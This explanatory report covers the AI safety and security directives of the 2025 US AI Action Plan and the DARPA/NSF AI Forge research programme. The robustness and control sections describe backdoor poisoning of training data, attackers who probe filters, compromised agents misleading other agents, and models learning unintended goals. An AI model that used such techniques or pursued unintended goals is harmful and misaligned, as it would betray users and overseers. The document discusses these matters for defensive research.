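# The AI Safety and Security Directives of the 2025 US AI Action Plan

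## What the plan asked agencies to do

America's AI Action Plan sets out the second Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The White House published it on July 23, 2025, six months after President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14179. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the plan's authors were Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP); David Sacks, the president's special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, in his second role as national security adviser. All three signed the introduction.

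Most of the plan is about other things than safety. On the official page, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, thirty headings stand under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. None of the thirty contains the word "safety". Much of the text concerns deregulation, data centers and exports, and Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025), in *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, a note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, described it as a deliberate turn away from the Biden administration's emphasis on risk management. The safety and security work sits under six headings scattered across all three pillars. Its footing in the introduction is a single principle: the government should guard advanced technology against misuse and theft, and "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". (The wording is in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025),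 an annotated copy from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.)

In October 2026, the administration still presented the plan as its AI strategy on the White House page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, next to a list of newer executive orders. That month, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported that a new presidential task force had 120 days to work out what should come next.

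### Recommendations without legal force

The plan's introduction gives its objective as "to articulate policy recommendations", and each heading is followed by a list of "recommended policy actions", or directives for short. As Rubin and colleagues point out, these require nothing of federal agencies or companies. Agency heads answer to the president, so they have a political reason to follow a directive, but an agency that ignores one breaks no law. Companies are under even less pressure to comply. Where a directive needs their help, as in the testing of new models, the White House asked for "partnership", which a developer can decline.

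The plan also provides no money, since only Congress can appropriate it. The American Action Forum argued in *The AI Action Plan* that the plan's steps to protect AI innovation could not be enforced unless Congress acted.

On the day the plan was released, Trump signed three executive orders on other parts of it. Unlike the plan, the orders bind agencies. They cover the politics of the language models that the government buys, permits for data centers, and technology exports, but not the safety and security directives. The procurement order gave the White House budget office 120 days to write guidance and gave agencies another 90 days to adopt procedures, according to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The export order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program.

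### From directive to delivery

Agencies carry out a directive in steps, and it can stall at any of them. An agency has to take up the directive and assign someone to it. It also needs money, which Congress appropriates or the agency moves from its existing funds. Then the agency hires staff or pays outside researchers, and only after that can it publish guidance, run tests or open a service. OSTP oversees this process, according to *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), the House Science Committee's briefing paper for a January 2026 hearing, but it does not control other agencies' budgets.

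The committee's paper includes a recommendation that had been partly carried out. The White House had recommended investment in automated laboratories that scientists can run remotely. The National Science Foundation (NSF) then opened a call for proposals worth up to $100 million, but no laboratory existed at that point.

Some of the directives endorsed work already under way, so an agency's doing what the plan recommended is weak evidence that it acted because of the plan. NSF asked the public for ideas about a new federal AI research strategy in April 2025, three months before the White House told agencies to give interpretability a prominent place in that strategy. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told his department's AI testing center to evaluate American and foreign systems, as two of the directives also ask.

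### Five terms

The technical words in these directives come without definitions. The House Science Committee supplied short ones, which are close to ordinary usage.

Interpretability is research that explains why an AI system behaves as it does. If a language model that screens visa applications flagged an applicant as a risk, for example, an interpretability researcher would try to find out what inside the model caused the flag, and whether the flag was based on the applicant's travel history or merely their surname.

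In the committee's paper, control means making sure that AI systems "remain in human control". In practice, this covers techniques that keep a system within the limits its operators set. For example, a company might let an AI agent edit its software but require an engineer's approval before the agent deletes anything.

Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working when someone deliberately tries to make it fail. For example, a drone's camera software is robust if it still recognizes a truck after the owner paints the roof with a pattern designed to confuse the software.

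An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, how reliably it performs, or what harm it could enable. A tester might ask a model several hundred questions about handling dangerous viruses and compare its score with that of trained virologists.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the group keeps changing. In late 2026 it includes the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Curi reported that the Commerce Department had already reviewed models from all three companies under a voluntary process.

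### The twenty directives

The plan repeatedly names two bodies in the Commerce Department. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the government's measurement and standards agency. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST known until June 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute, tests AI models. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the military. DOD, DOE and DHS are the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security; CISA is the cybersecurity agency within DHS; and ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies. The verbs below come from the plan's text, which is available in plain form in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies.

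| Heading | Directive | Lead | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, control and robustness | Research program on all three subjects | DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | Launch |
| | Place for all three in the national AI research strategy | None named | Prioritize |
| | Hackathon in which academics test AI systems | DOD, DOE, CAISI, DHS and NSF jointly | Coordinate |
| Evaluations ecosystem | Guidelines for agencies' own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | Publish |
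| | Science of measuring and evaluating AI | NIST, DOE, NSF and others | Support |
| | Meetings of agencies and researchers, at least twice a year | CAISI | Convene |
| | Testbeds for trying out AI in real-world settings | DOE and NSF | Invest |
| | NIST AI Consortium, for new measurement methods | Commerce Department | Convene |
| National security risks in frontier models | Tests of frontier systems, with their developers | CAISI | Evaluate |
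| | Security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | CAISI | Evaluate and assess |
| | Recruitment of leading AI researchers | None named | Prioritize |
| | National security evaluations | CAISI, with security agencies and research institutions | Build, maintain, update |
| Critical infrastructure cybersecurity | AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) | DHS | Establish |
| | Guidance to companies on AI-specific threats | DHS | Issue and maintain |
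| | Passing of known AI vulnerabilities to companies | None named | Ensure |
| Secure-by-design | DOD's existing AI frameworks and toolkits | DOD | Continue to refine |
| | Intelligence community standard on AI assurance | ODNI | Publish |
| Incident response | AI in the standards and equipment of response teams | NIST, including CAISI | Partner |
| | AI in CISA's incident and vulnerability playbooks | None named | Modify |
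| | Responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information | DOD, DHS and ODNI | Encourage |

Counts of the plan's actions vary. Steakin (2025), in *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China*, gave a total of over 90, and the American Action Forum counted 103. Curl, who sorted the actions by agency on a personal website, counted 125 to 150, depending on how actions shared by several agencies are treated. The twenty make up about a fifth of the plan's actions on the two lower counts.

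The plan assigns much of this work to CAISI, naming it in twelve of the twenty directives as leader, partner or adviser. In Curl's list for the whole plan, CAISI has sixteen tasks, as many as the entire Department of Defense.

Four directives have no lead. For two of them, the lead is easy to guess, since another part of the plan puts OSTP in charge of the national research strategy, and CISA can revise its own playbooks. But the plan doesn't assign any particular agency to recruit AI researchers across the government, or to pass known vulnerabilities from federal agencies to the companies that need to know about them. The hackathon has five joint organizers, with none in charge.

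### Why the White House wanted the research

The White House gave a military reason for interpretability research. It argued that engineers know in outline how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. This makes AI systems hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defense or other settings "where lives are at stake". Breakthroughs, it argued, would let the United States get the full benefit of AI in national security.

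So the plan's aim is wider use, and it presents the risk from poorly understood systems as an obstacle to that use. This may matter little for the research at first, because a method for finding out why a model misread a radar image could also help someone who suspects a model of deceiving its users. It could matter later, if a sponsor that wants dependable military systems decides they are dependable enough and stops funding the research.

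The argument is weaker at one point than it looks, because people rely on many things they cannot fully explain, including some medicines, after long testing has shown how they behave. The directives on evaluation rest on the same idea. But testing gives the least assurance when the conditions of use differ from those of the test, as they often do in war, and that is when an explanation of the model's inner workings would be most useful. The two groups of directives are therefore more closely connected than their separate headings suggest. The subject was still on the government's agenda after the plan's first year. A national security technology strategy of August 2026 includes interpretability and control, and adversarial robustness, in its list of critical AI subfields, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026).

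The White House gave a different reason for testing American frontier models. It said the most capable systems may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Because American companies lead, the dangers in their models are "likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will have. By this reasoning, CAISI tests American models partly to learn about future foreign ones, and the tests stay useful only while American companies lead.

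### Related directives elsewhere in the plan

Some related directives appear outside the six headings. Under the heading on free speech, the White House told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Under the heading on military data centers, it asked DOD, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST to lead work on technical standards that would make those centers resistant to the most capable state attackers. Elsewhere, it asked DOD, DHS and CAISI to help AI developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders, and several agencies to collect intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

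The directive to build, maintain and update national security evaluations appears twice in the plan, with the same wording, under frontier models and under biosecurity. The plan doesn't explain why. It may be deliberate, since such evaluations cover biological weapons among other risks, or it may be an editing mistake. Because the repetition adds no task, the count of twenty includes the directive once.

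### What the wording leaves open

None of the twenty directives specifies an amount of money. That includes the directive to "invest" in testbeds and those on the DARPA program and the AI-ISAC, neither of which can exist without a budget.

The plan also sets no deadlines for agencies. The only number relating to time is "at least twice per year", for CAISI's meetings. The introduction describes the goals as being for "near-term execution". Crowell & Moring's *White House AI Action Plan Seeks to Establish Dominance, Boost Innovation* (2025), a note to the law firm's clients, took that to mean the next year, but the plan does not require agencies to act by then.

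It is also hard to tell when some of the directives have been completed. About half would produce something an outsider can look for, such as a research program, a set of guidelines, an information-sharing center or a revised playbook. The rest use verbs like "support", "prioritize" and "encourage", which an agency can claim to be doing indefinitely while doing very little.

No agency has to report its progress to the public. The White House asked CAISI to publish the results of its censorship studies of Chinese models "as appropriate", but did not ask it to publish the evaluations it requested of American frontier models. It also did not specify whether CAISI should tell the developer, the president or the public if it finds a model dangerous, or whether anyone can delay the release. The closest the White House came to a rule for companies was a suggestion, in the text introducing the evaluation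 directives, that regulators should "over time" explore using evaluations when they apply existing law.

The security headings have a similar gap. The plan's broadest statement on secure-by-design AI, meaning AI with security built in from the start, appears in the introductory text on critical infrastructure. It calls for all AI in safety-critical or homeland security uses to be secure-by-design, robust and resilient, but no directive makes anyone responsible for achieving this. The two directives under the secure-by-design heading both concern the military and the intelligence agencies. For hospitals and water utilities, the plan offers only the general principle and any guidance DHS issues on AI threats.

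The plan was firmer on biosecurity than on AI systems. It called for requiring every institution with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA and similar material only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and it asked for "enforcement mechanisms" in place of "voluntary attestation". None of the twenty directives on AI systems contains anything comparable.

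## AI Forge, the DARPA and NSF research programme

The first of the twenty directives told DARPA to launch a research program on interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and NSF. DARPA and NSF announced the program that followed, AI Forge, on June 1, 2026, a little over ten months after the White House published the plan. It aims to pay university teams to work for a year on problems that defense and intelligence agencies have with advanced AI, and to give them models and computing power that few universities can afford.

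Before the plan was published, the Federation of American Scientists urged the White House, in *Emerging Technology*, to make AI assurance and security a research priority in it. The federation gave DARPA as an example of an agency with relevant expertise.

### From a workshop to a forum

DARPA began by asking future users what they needed. In January 2026 it held a workshop for eight frontier AI companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies, and other officials to agree on a list of open problems. Matthew Marge (2026), the program's manager at DARPA, described the result in *Frontier AI for National Security* as a "consensus-driven technical roadmap". DARPA did not say which companies came. Its accounts of the workshop mention no one from a university, although university researchers will do the work.

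DARPA's roadmap, *AI Forge*, came out on June 1. It contains fifteen challenges, five in each of three research "thrusts": interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA intends to revise the list every six months because the field changes quickly.

On the same day, DARPA asked universities what they could contribute. Its request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), allowed each university one reply of up to eight pages, due by June 22 and approved by its provost or head of research. DARPA wanted to know how each university ranked the three thrusts and whether it had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30 days. DARPA offered no money at this stage, and warned that it would share the replies with representatives of the frontier companies once they joined.

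DARPA received nearly 130 replies and took them as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. The replies are weaker evidence of demand than DARPA claimed, because a university can write eight pages with little effort, and DARPA was using the replies to build a register of institutions for a program that would soon award grants.

DARPA's launch announcement *AI Forge* (2026) and NSF's counterpart both promised that a nonprofit would run a "forum" of universities, companies and agencies from summer 2026. The nonprofit is Riverside Research, which does research for the defense and intelligence agencies. The company GovSignals operates the website. According to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, the first cycle had closed to applicants by late August.

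### Who decides and who may apply

GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the programme's procedure. Riverside Research posts a call for proposals, and universities respond with a five-page abstract. A Governing Council picks some of the teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners, with whom Riverside negotiates subcontracts. Each winning project, or "Project Venture", lasts twelve months and ends with a demonstration to the council.

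In Marge's diagram of the program, DARPA leads the council and NSF co-leads it. The frontier companies sit on a scientific advisory board, and a second advisory board covers national security. The diagram does not show CAISI separately, although the White House named it alongside NSF in the directive. GovSignals, however, lists CAISI among the government sponsors, along with the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, Cyber Command and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies.

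Only US universities and military academies may apply. National laboratories and federally funded research centers cannot take part, even as subcontractors. Independent nonprofits, which do a good deal of AI safety research, could take part only by joining a university's team with Riverside's approval. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Researchers on work visas can join in other roles once the government approves them.

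A university may submit only one abstract per cycle, on one challenge. If two groups at the same university apply, the program reviews only the first valid submission. The rule limits the number of submissions and gives less famous universities a better chance, but it probably excludes good proposals from places such as Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, where several groups could have applied. Stanford and Princeton were not on the August list of members.

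### Models, computing and intellectual property

Besides money, DARPA mainly offers universities access to "frontier-scale compute and models", which in the first cycle means cloud services. Each team estimates the computing time and model credits it needs, and keeps those costs out of its main budget. GovSignals gives no ceiling per project, but asks for a realistic estimate with reasons.

Credits normally let researchers send prompts to a model and receive answers through an interface, which is enough to study the model's behavior. Tracing how the model produces an answer, however, requires reading and changing the numbers inside it while it runs. The published terms do not guarantee this access for the companies' closed models. Teams studying internal mechanisms may therefore have to use open-weight models and then show that their findings also apply to the models agencies buy.

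AI Forge's results are meant to be open. DARPA told universities that could not accept shared intellectual property not to reply to its request for information. The later rules require teams to disclose any earlier intellectual property their project depends on, and call for permissive open-source licenses, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the work. Frontier companies can therefore put the results straight into their products. DARPA wants this because its hypothesis is that shared early-stage research will speed up adoption by industry and government. Foreign developers can also use whatever the teams publish, and attackers can study the defenses.

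### How causal interpretability works

In its first interpretability challenge, DARPA asks for methods that identify what caused an output. It says many current methods can establish only that a feature correlated with the output.

Suppose researchers find two features in the model that screens visa applications, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that represents something. One is active when the applicant has a surname common in a certain region, and the other when the travel history has a gap. Out of 100 applicants, 50 have such a surname, and 40 of these have a gap, perhaps because airlines in the region keep poor records. Of the other 50, only 10 have a gap. The model flags everyone with a gap and does not use surnames in its calculation.

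The travel-gap feature causes the flags, but an investigator who looks only at correlations could conclude that the surname feature does, because the model flags 80% of the applicants with the surname and 20% of the rest. To test this, the investigator reruns the same 100 applications with the surname feature forced to zero and everything else unchanged. The model still flags the same 50 people. When the investigator forces the travel-gap feature to zero instead, all 50 flags disappear, and when they force it on, the model flags all 100 applicants.

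A correlation compares P(flag | feature on) with P(flag | feature off), which gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the surname feature. An intervention compares P(flag | do(feature on)) with P(flag | do(feature off)), where "do" means the investigator set the feature instead of waiting for it to occur. This gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the surname feature and 1 − 0 = 1 for the travel gap. The model still flags people from the region four times as often as others, which may well be unfair, but the agency now knows it has to change how the model treats missing records.

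Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a real language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced its internal features for Texas with features for California, it answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step.

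Such experiments can also mislead. Large networks often have spare mechanisms, so when a researcher switches one off and nothing changes, another may have taken over. Forcing a feature to an unusual value can damage the model in ways unrelated to the feature's normal role. A result for one set of prompts may not hold for another. This last problem is the hardest for DARPA, which wants operators to predict how a mechanism will behave under stress and how a model's logic shifts while in use.

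### Interpretability research in late 2026

Researchers need to know which parts of a model are meaningful before they can intervene on them. Neurons, the basic units of a network, are the obvious candidates. For years, the standard view was that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts because a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Many researchers therefore trained a second network to separate these concepts into cleaner features. But the second network makes its own errors, and an explanation based on it may partly describe those errors.

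Two results from the autumn of 2026 suggest that this step may often be unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons are mostly understandable, and estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

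If these findings hold for the largest models, causal experiments become simpler because researchers can intervene directly on the neurons, but most of DARPA's challenge would remain unsolved. A single answer can involve many neurons, and researchers could know what each one usually does without knowing which combination produced a particular decision. The 90% is also an estimate for one model, and the remaining 10% could matter in the unusual cases that worry an agency.

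DARPA wrote its first list before either result appeared, so teams that applied in the summer based their plans on older assumptions. This is a fair argument for revising the challenges every six months.

### The other interpretability challenges

The second challenge concerns failures that build up over a long series of steps, in systems whose internals the investigator cannot see. For example, an AI agent that manages spare parts might order the wrong engine on day 20 because it misread a supplier's note on day 3. An investigator can replay the sequence with one event changed and see whether the mistake goes away. With 1,000 events, that takes up to 1,000 replays. If two events caused the failure jointly, there are 499,500 pairs to consider. DARPA is therefore asking for tools that monitor a system continuously and keep trustworthy records, so that investigators have fewer possibilities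 to test. Model credits are enough for this work.

DARPA also wants to automate interpretability, because experts cannot study every model by hand. It warns that an automatic explanation can sound right but be wrong, which would lead people to trust the system too much. One way to check an explanation is to test what it predicts. If a tool labels a neuron as responding to the names of ships, the neuron should not activate on a new text about trains.

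Another challenge applies the same aims to AI agents, which set goals, make plans, use software tools and store memories. Explanations must then cover a whole course of action. DARPA suggests looking for behavioral "fingerprints", recurring patterns that would let investigators recognize a common kind of failure or trace odd behavior to a particular stage of training.

The last interpretability challenge is to check scientific results from AI systems with more knowledge than the people reviewing them. In mathematics, a computer can verify a formal proof line by line, but no comparable check exists for a proposed explanation of how a drug works. DARPA wants better ways to combine uncertain judgments from experts and AI evaluators, and to test whether the evaluators are reliable. This has little to do with explaining a model's behavior, and DARPA moved it out of interpretability in the second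 cycle.

### Adversarial robustness

The robustness challenges begin with training data. An attacker can "poison" a model by planting files in its training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in certain circumstances. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee the integrity of data collected from the whole internet, and notes that a small, constant number of bad files can be enough, which means an attacker does not necessarily need more files as the training data grows. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents could create a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much data as the smallest.

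In response, DARPA is looking for models that stay reliable even when some of the data is bad. It suggests, among other approaches, putting a provable limit on the influence of any suspect part of the data. A method already exists for small models that sort things into two classes. Developers divide the files among, say, 101 models and take a majority vote. Each file reaches only one model, so one poisoned file can change at most one vote. If the vote is 70 to 31, an attacker must change 20 votes to reverse the result, which takes at least 20 poisoned files. But each model learns from only about a hundredth of the data, which would be a poor way to build a frontier model. The research problem is to find a guarantee that works at that scale.

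The second robustness challenge is defending against attackers who learn from their failures. If a filter stops all but one in 1,000 malicious prompts and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.999^1000). DARPA expects AI attackers to make thousands of attempts per second, and a good attacker will also improve with practice. The agency wants defenses that recognize probing early, respond in proportion to the risk and make attacks require more resources, while keeping the system usable for everyone else.

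The third concerns groups of AI agents. If an adversary takes over one agent, it can feed false information to the others. Computer scientists have long known how a group can reach agreement when some members lie. With unsigned messages, the group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f liars, so four agents can tolerate one. But ten copies of the same AI model share the same weaknesses, so a trick that works on one may work on all ten. DARPA's stated goal is agents that are "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure, which looks very ambitious given these shared weaknesses.

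DARPA also wants to secure systems that keep learning while in use. Such a system has to distinguish a real change in the world, such as the first snow on a battlefield, from false data supplied by an enemy. Slow attacks are especially hard to catch. A check that allows accuracy to drop by 0.1 percentage points per update would allow a drop of 10 points over 100 updates. DARPA would also like a way to make a model unlearn bad data without full retraining. However, it has already decided that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, and it did not ask whether the military should wait before using such systems in combat.

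The fifth challenge is measurement. Officials who certify a system need to know how well it withstands an attacker who adapts, but scores against a fixed list of known attacks tend to overstate its security. DARPA wants common definitions of attacks, realistic test environments and results that another laboratory can reproduce.

### The control thrust

DARPA defines control as techniques for building AI systems that "reliably execute human intent". The five challenges range from the design of a model to the evidence an agency should have before using it. They cover cases where people specify a goal badly and cases where a system learns goals its operators did not intend. The second is a central concern of AI safety research. DARPA is interested in current systems but says the work should also help people keep meaningful control over more capable ones later. The people who reposted Marge's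 letter to universities on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, called the program's work "a crucial step" toward getting alignment research into government and military use.

### The second cycle

For the second cycle, DARPA cut the fifteen challenges to nine and added a fourth thrust, AI assurance, which concerns the evidence for trusting a system in a particular use. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives the new list.

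| Thrust | First cycle | Second cycle | Aim in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 challenges | 2 challenges | Detect failures early and establish their causes |
| Control | 5 | 3 | Keep authority over agents as goals change and capabilities grow |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 | Preserve a mission under attack and recover afterward |
| Assurance | None | 2 | Verify difficult results and justify continued trust |

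One of the two assurance challenges, how to check scientific results beyond human expertise, was previously under interpretability. The other is how an agency can keep justifying its trust in a system as conditions change, which extends a first-cycle control challenge on evaluation before deployment. So the fourth thrust partly moves existing topics to where they fit better. The control thrust has more new material, and research that AI systems carry out on their own now has its own challenge there.

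The wording is also closer to what a commander would ask. "Scaling causal interpretability" has become "establish causal accountability", and multi-agent systems and continual learning no longer have separate headings under robustness. The broader headings give applicants more freedom but will make it harder to judge later whether a project solved the problem it was funded to work on.

GovSignals announced that the schedule for the next round would appear on October 23. On November 25 its page still showed that notice and no schedule.

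### Money and awards

DARPA and NSF gave no total budget for AI Forge in the program's report, request for information or launch announcements. In June, DARPA gave a range of $750,000 to "$3M or higher" per venture and expected to make "several" awards a year. GovSignals reported a first-cycle cap of $1.5 million, apparently per venture, including labor and overhead.

Without a total, it is still possible to work out what different sums would buy.

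| Cost per venture | Ventures for $10 million | One for each of the 15 original challenges | One for each of 129 universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| $750,000 | 13 | $11.25 million | $96.75 million |
| $1.5 million | 6 | $22.5 million | $193.5 million |
| $3 million | 3 | $45 million | $387 million |

If "several" means five a year, the awards would cost up to $7.5 million at the first-cycle cap, and about one member university in 26 would get one. Ten a year would cost up to $15 million and reach about one in 13. Five awards would leave most of the fifteen original challenges without a project in a given year, and ten would still leave out a good part of them. These are small sums for DARPA, which put more than $2 billion into AI from 2018 through its AI Next campaign, according to DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. Teams would also get computing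 time and model credits, which could be worth a lot to a university, but neither agency has put a value on them.

The length of the awards may matter as much as their size. A venture can pay for faculty time, postdoctoral researchers and students, but only for twelve months, while a doctorate usually takes around five years. Universities will find it hard to hire people for such a short period. The short term suits teams that want to test an existing method on larger models better than it suits teams with an untried idea, although DARPA describes the ventures as high-risk research.

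On August 26, GovSignals counted 129 participating institutions, no active ventures and no published results. DARPA's program page listed no winners in late October, nor did the second-cycle page a month later. Some awards may have been under negotiation by then, since Riverside has to agree on a subcontract with each winner. But sixteen months after the White House asked for the program, its public output was a research agenda, a membership list and one completed call for proposals.

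### Do companies neglect this research?

DARPA justifies AI Forge by arguing that private industry underfunds the work because it lacks "immediate commercial payoff". Marge said in August that "the market will not solve this organically."

This is hard to believe for much of the list. Two companies, Goodfire and Anthropic, produced the two neuron results from the autumn and the experiment with Dallas and Sacramento. Anthropic also took part in the poisoning study. Companies have good commercial reasons to do such work. A bank that uses an AI agent wants to know why the agent made a bad payment, and a developer whose model obeys a malicious web page will lose customers. DARPA credits the recent progress in causal interpretability to "academic research", which leaves out much of what the companies have done.

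The claim is stronger for problems that few paying customers have. Few businesses need AI that can keep learning while a foreign army feeds it false data, satisfy a military certification official, or keep data at different levels of classification apart, so a company could reasonably decide that the market is too small. DARPA says it wants to complement commercial work, not duplicate it, but several of the fifteen challenges are broad enough to allow a good deal of duplication.

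Marge also argues, more convincingly, that some research needs both computing power and breadth. Companies have the computing power but concentrate on a narrow range of questions, while universities study a wide range without the computing power. The argument can hold even if companies spend heavily on interpretability, and it explains why DARPA offers model access as well as grants.

Another reason to fund universities, which DARPA does not emphasize, is their independence from the companies that make the models. A company has an interest in how its own model's behavior is explained, so an agency deciding whether to buy the model would benefit from methods developed by someone else. Open licenses help by letting outsiders check the tools. But the frontier companies helped choose the challenges and advise the program, and DARPA invites them to "help shape the verification infrastructure"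 for future AI systems. If university teams also depend on those companies for model access, they will be less independent than their place outside industry suggests.

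## Other federal funding for interpretability and robustness research

AI Forge addresses one of the plan's three directives on interpretability, control and robustness. The other two called for including these subjects in the national AI research strategy and for holding a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems. Neither had produced a public result by early December 2026. This research also receives federal money in other ways, mostly through NSF, but the amounts are hard to determine.

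### The missing research strategy

The National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan guides what kinds of AI research federal agencies fund over the following three to five years. The Biden administration issued the latest version in 2023. The government posted the replies to its April 2025 request for ideas in June 2025, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), a notice from NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research. In January 2026, the House Science Committee reported only this request and the White House's recommendation. Eighteen months after the replies were posted, there was still no sign of a new plan.

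OSTP also has to produce a separate AI plan, which is easy to confuse with the research strategy. In the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), OSTP and the National Security Council committed to coordinating more detailed plans for each critical technology, including AI. The AI plan could well cover interpretability, which that document lists as a critical subfield. But it would serve national security, while the research strategy is supposed to guide civilian agencies too.

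### Two memos, ten months apart

Without a strategy, the best guide to the administration's priorities is the annual memo that OSTP and the White House budget office send to agencies. The memo provides no money, but agencies are expected to follow it when they draft their budgets. The budget office then decides what goes into the president's request to Congress.

The first memo after the plan came out two months later and was encouraging. *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025) listed four areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research, two of which were the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems" and adversarial robustness, resilience and security. Vought and Kratsios also asked for better methods of evaluating AI. The memo set research priorities for one budget year, and the White House wanted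 the research strategy to do much the same for several.

By contrast, the next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation* (Kratsios and Vought, July 2026), did not mention interpretability, AI control or adversarial robustness in its fourteen pages. Its AI priority was the Genesis Mission, a program to use AI to double the productivity of American science within a decade. Kratsios and Vought wrote that the mission was designed to avoid crowding areas of AI research "where private capital is already abundant".

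An agency could still propose an interpretability program. Kratsios and Vought also told agencies to favor work that industry is unlikely to do on its own, and to give computer science a larger share of their research money. The agency could cite those instructions and DARPA's argument that the market underfunds interpretability. But it would have to make the case itself, whereas a year earlier it could have pointed to the memo. A month after Kratsios and Vought's instructions, the national security strategy told agencies to keep a "dedicated focus" on its critical technologies. Together, the documents suggest that the White House now sees interpretability mainly as a defense and security subject.

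In their July memo, Kratsios and Vought recommended more grants of five years or longer, with all the money committed in the first year. Such grants would suit this research well and would last at least five times as long as an AI Forge project.

### No trace of the hackathon

The White House wanted the hackathon to attract top American academics, who would look for security flaws in AI systems and check how transparent and effective the systems are and how well operators can control their use. By December 2026, none of its five organizers had announced a date, participants or results.

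The nearest match to the hackathon proposed in the plan is the *"AI versus AI" Hackathon*, which the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's weather and ocean agency, scheduled for April 20–24, 2026. On the event page, NOAA invited participants to use AI tools to improve the testing, cybersecurity and efficiency of its own AI models. Both hackathons involve security, but NOAA is not one of the five organizers named in the plan and did not connect its event with the plan.

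Such an event is feasible. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people tested language models from eight companies at the DEF CON hacker conference, with the Biden White House's support. A hackathon would also cost little compared with the other directives. The more likely obstacle is that the White House put nobody in charge. The agencies may have held a closed event, since they would have reason to keep newly found flaws quiet, but an open call to academics is hard to keep secret. Such a gap in the public record is not unusual. In late August, the Wilson Center think tank's audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), classed 33 of the plan's 103 recommendations as "not publicly verifiable."

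### CLARA

Another DARPA program, CLARA, has similar aims but takes a very different approach from most interpretability research. It funds AI systems that are explainable because of how they are built. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, CLARA combines machine learning with automated reasoning, software that derives conclusions from explicit rules. Machine learning can handle messy data but is hard to explain, while automated reasoning can justify every step but is inflexible and slows down badly on large problems.

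One of DARPA's example uses is treating a patient with several illnesses. A neural network might infer from test results that the patient's kidneys are failing. A reasoning program would then apply rules from doctors, such as "never give drug A to a patient with failing kidneys" and "if drug A is ruled out, give drug B unless the patient has liver disease". It would recommend drug B and print the rules it applied, so a doctor could check each one.

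The printout does not show why the network classified the kidneys as failing. If a recommendation depends on three such classifications, each correct 95% of the time and independent of the others, all three will be correct in about 86% of cases (0.95³). About one recommendation in seven will therefore rest on at least one false premise, even though the reasoning is always valid. DARPA is therefore also asking for "end-to-end" explainability tools, which would have to cover the learned parts.

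The other difficulty is speed. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in more than a billion ways (2³⁰), and a reasoning program that had to check them all would be too slow for an emergency. Teams must show that their methods stay fast enough as problems grow, which usually requires restricting the kinds of rules the program can use.

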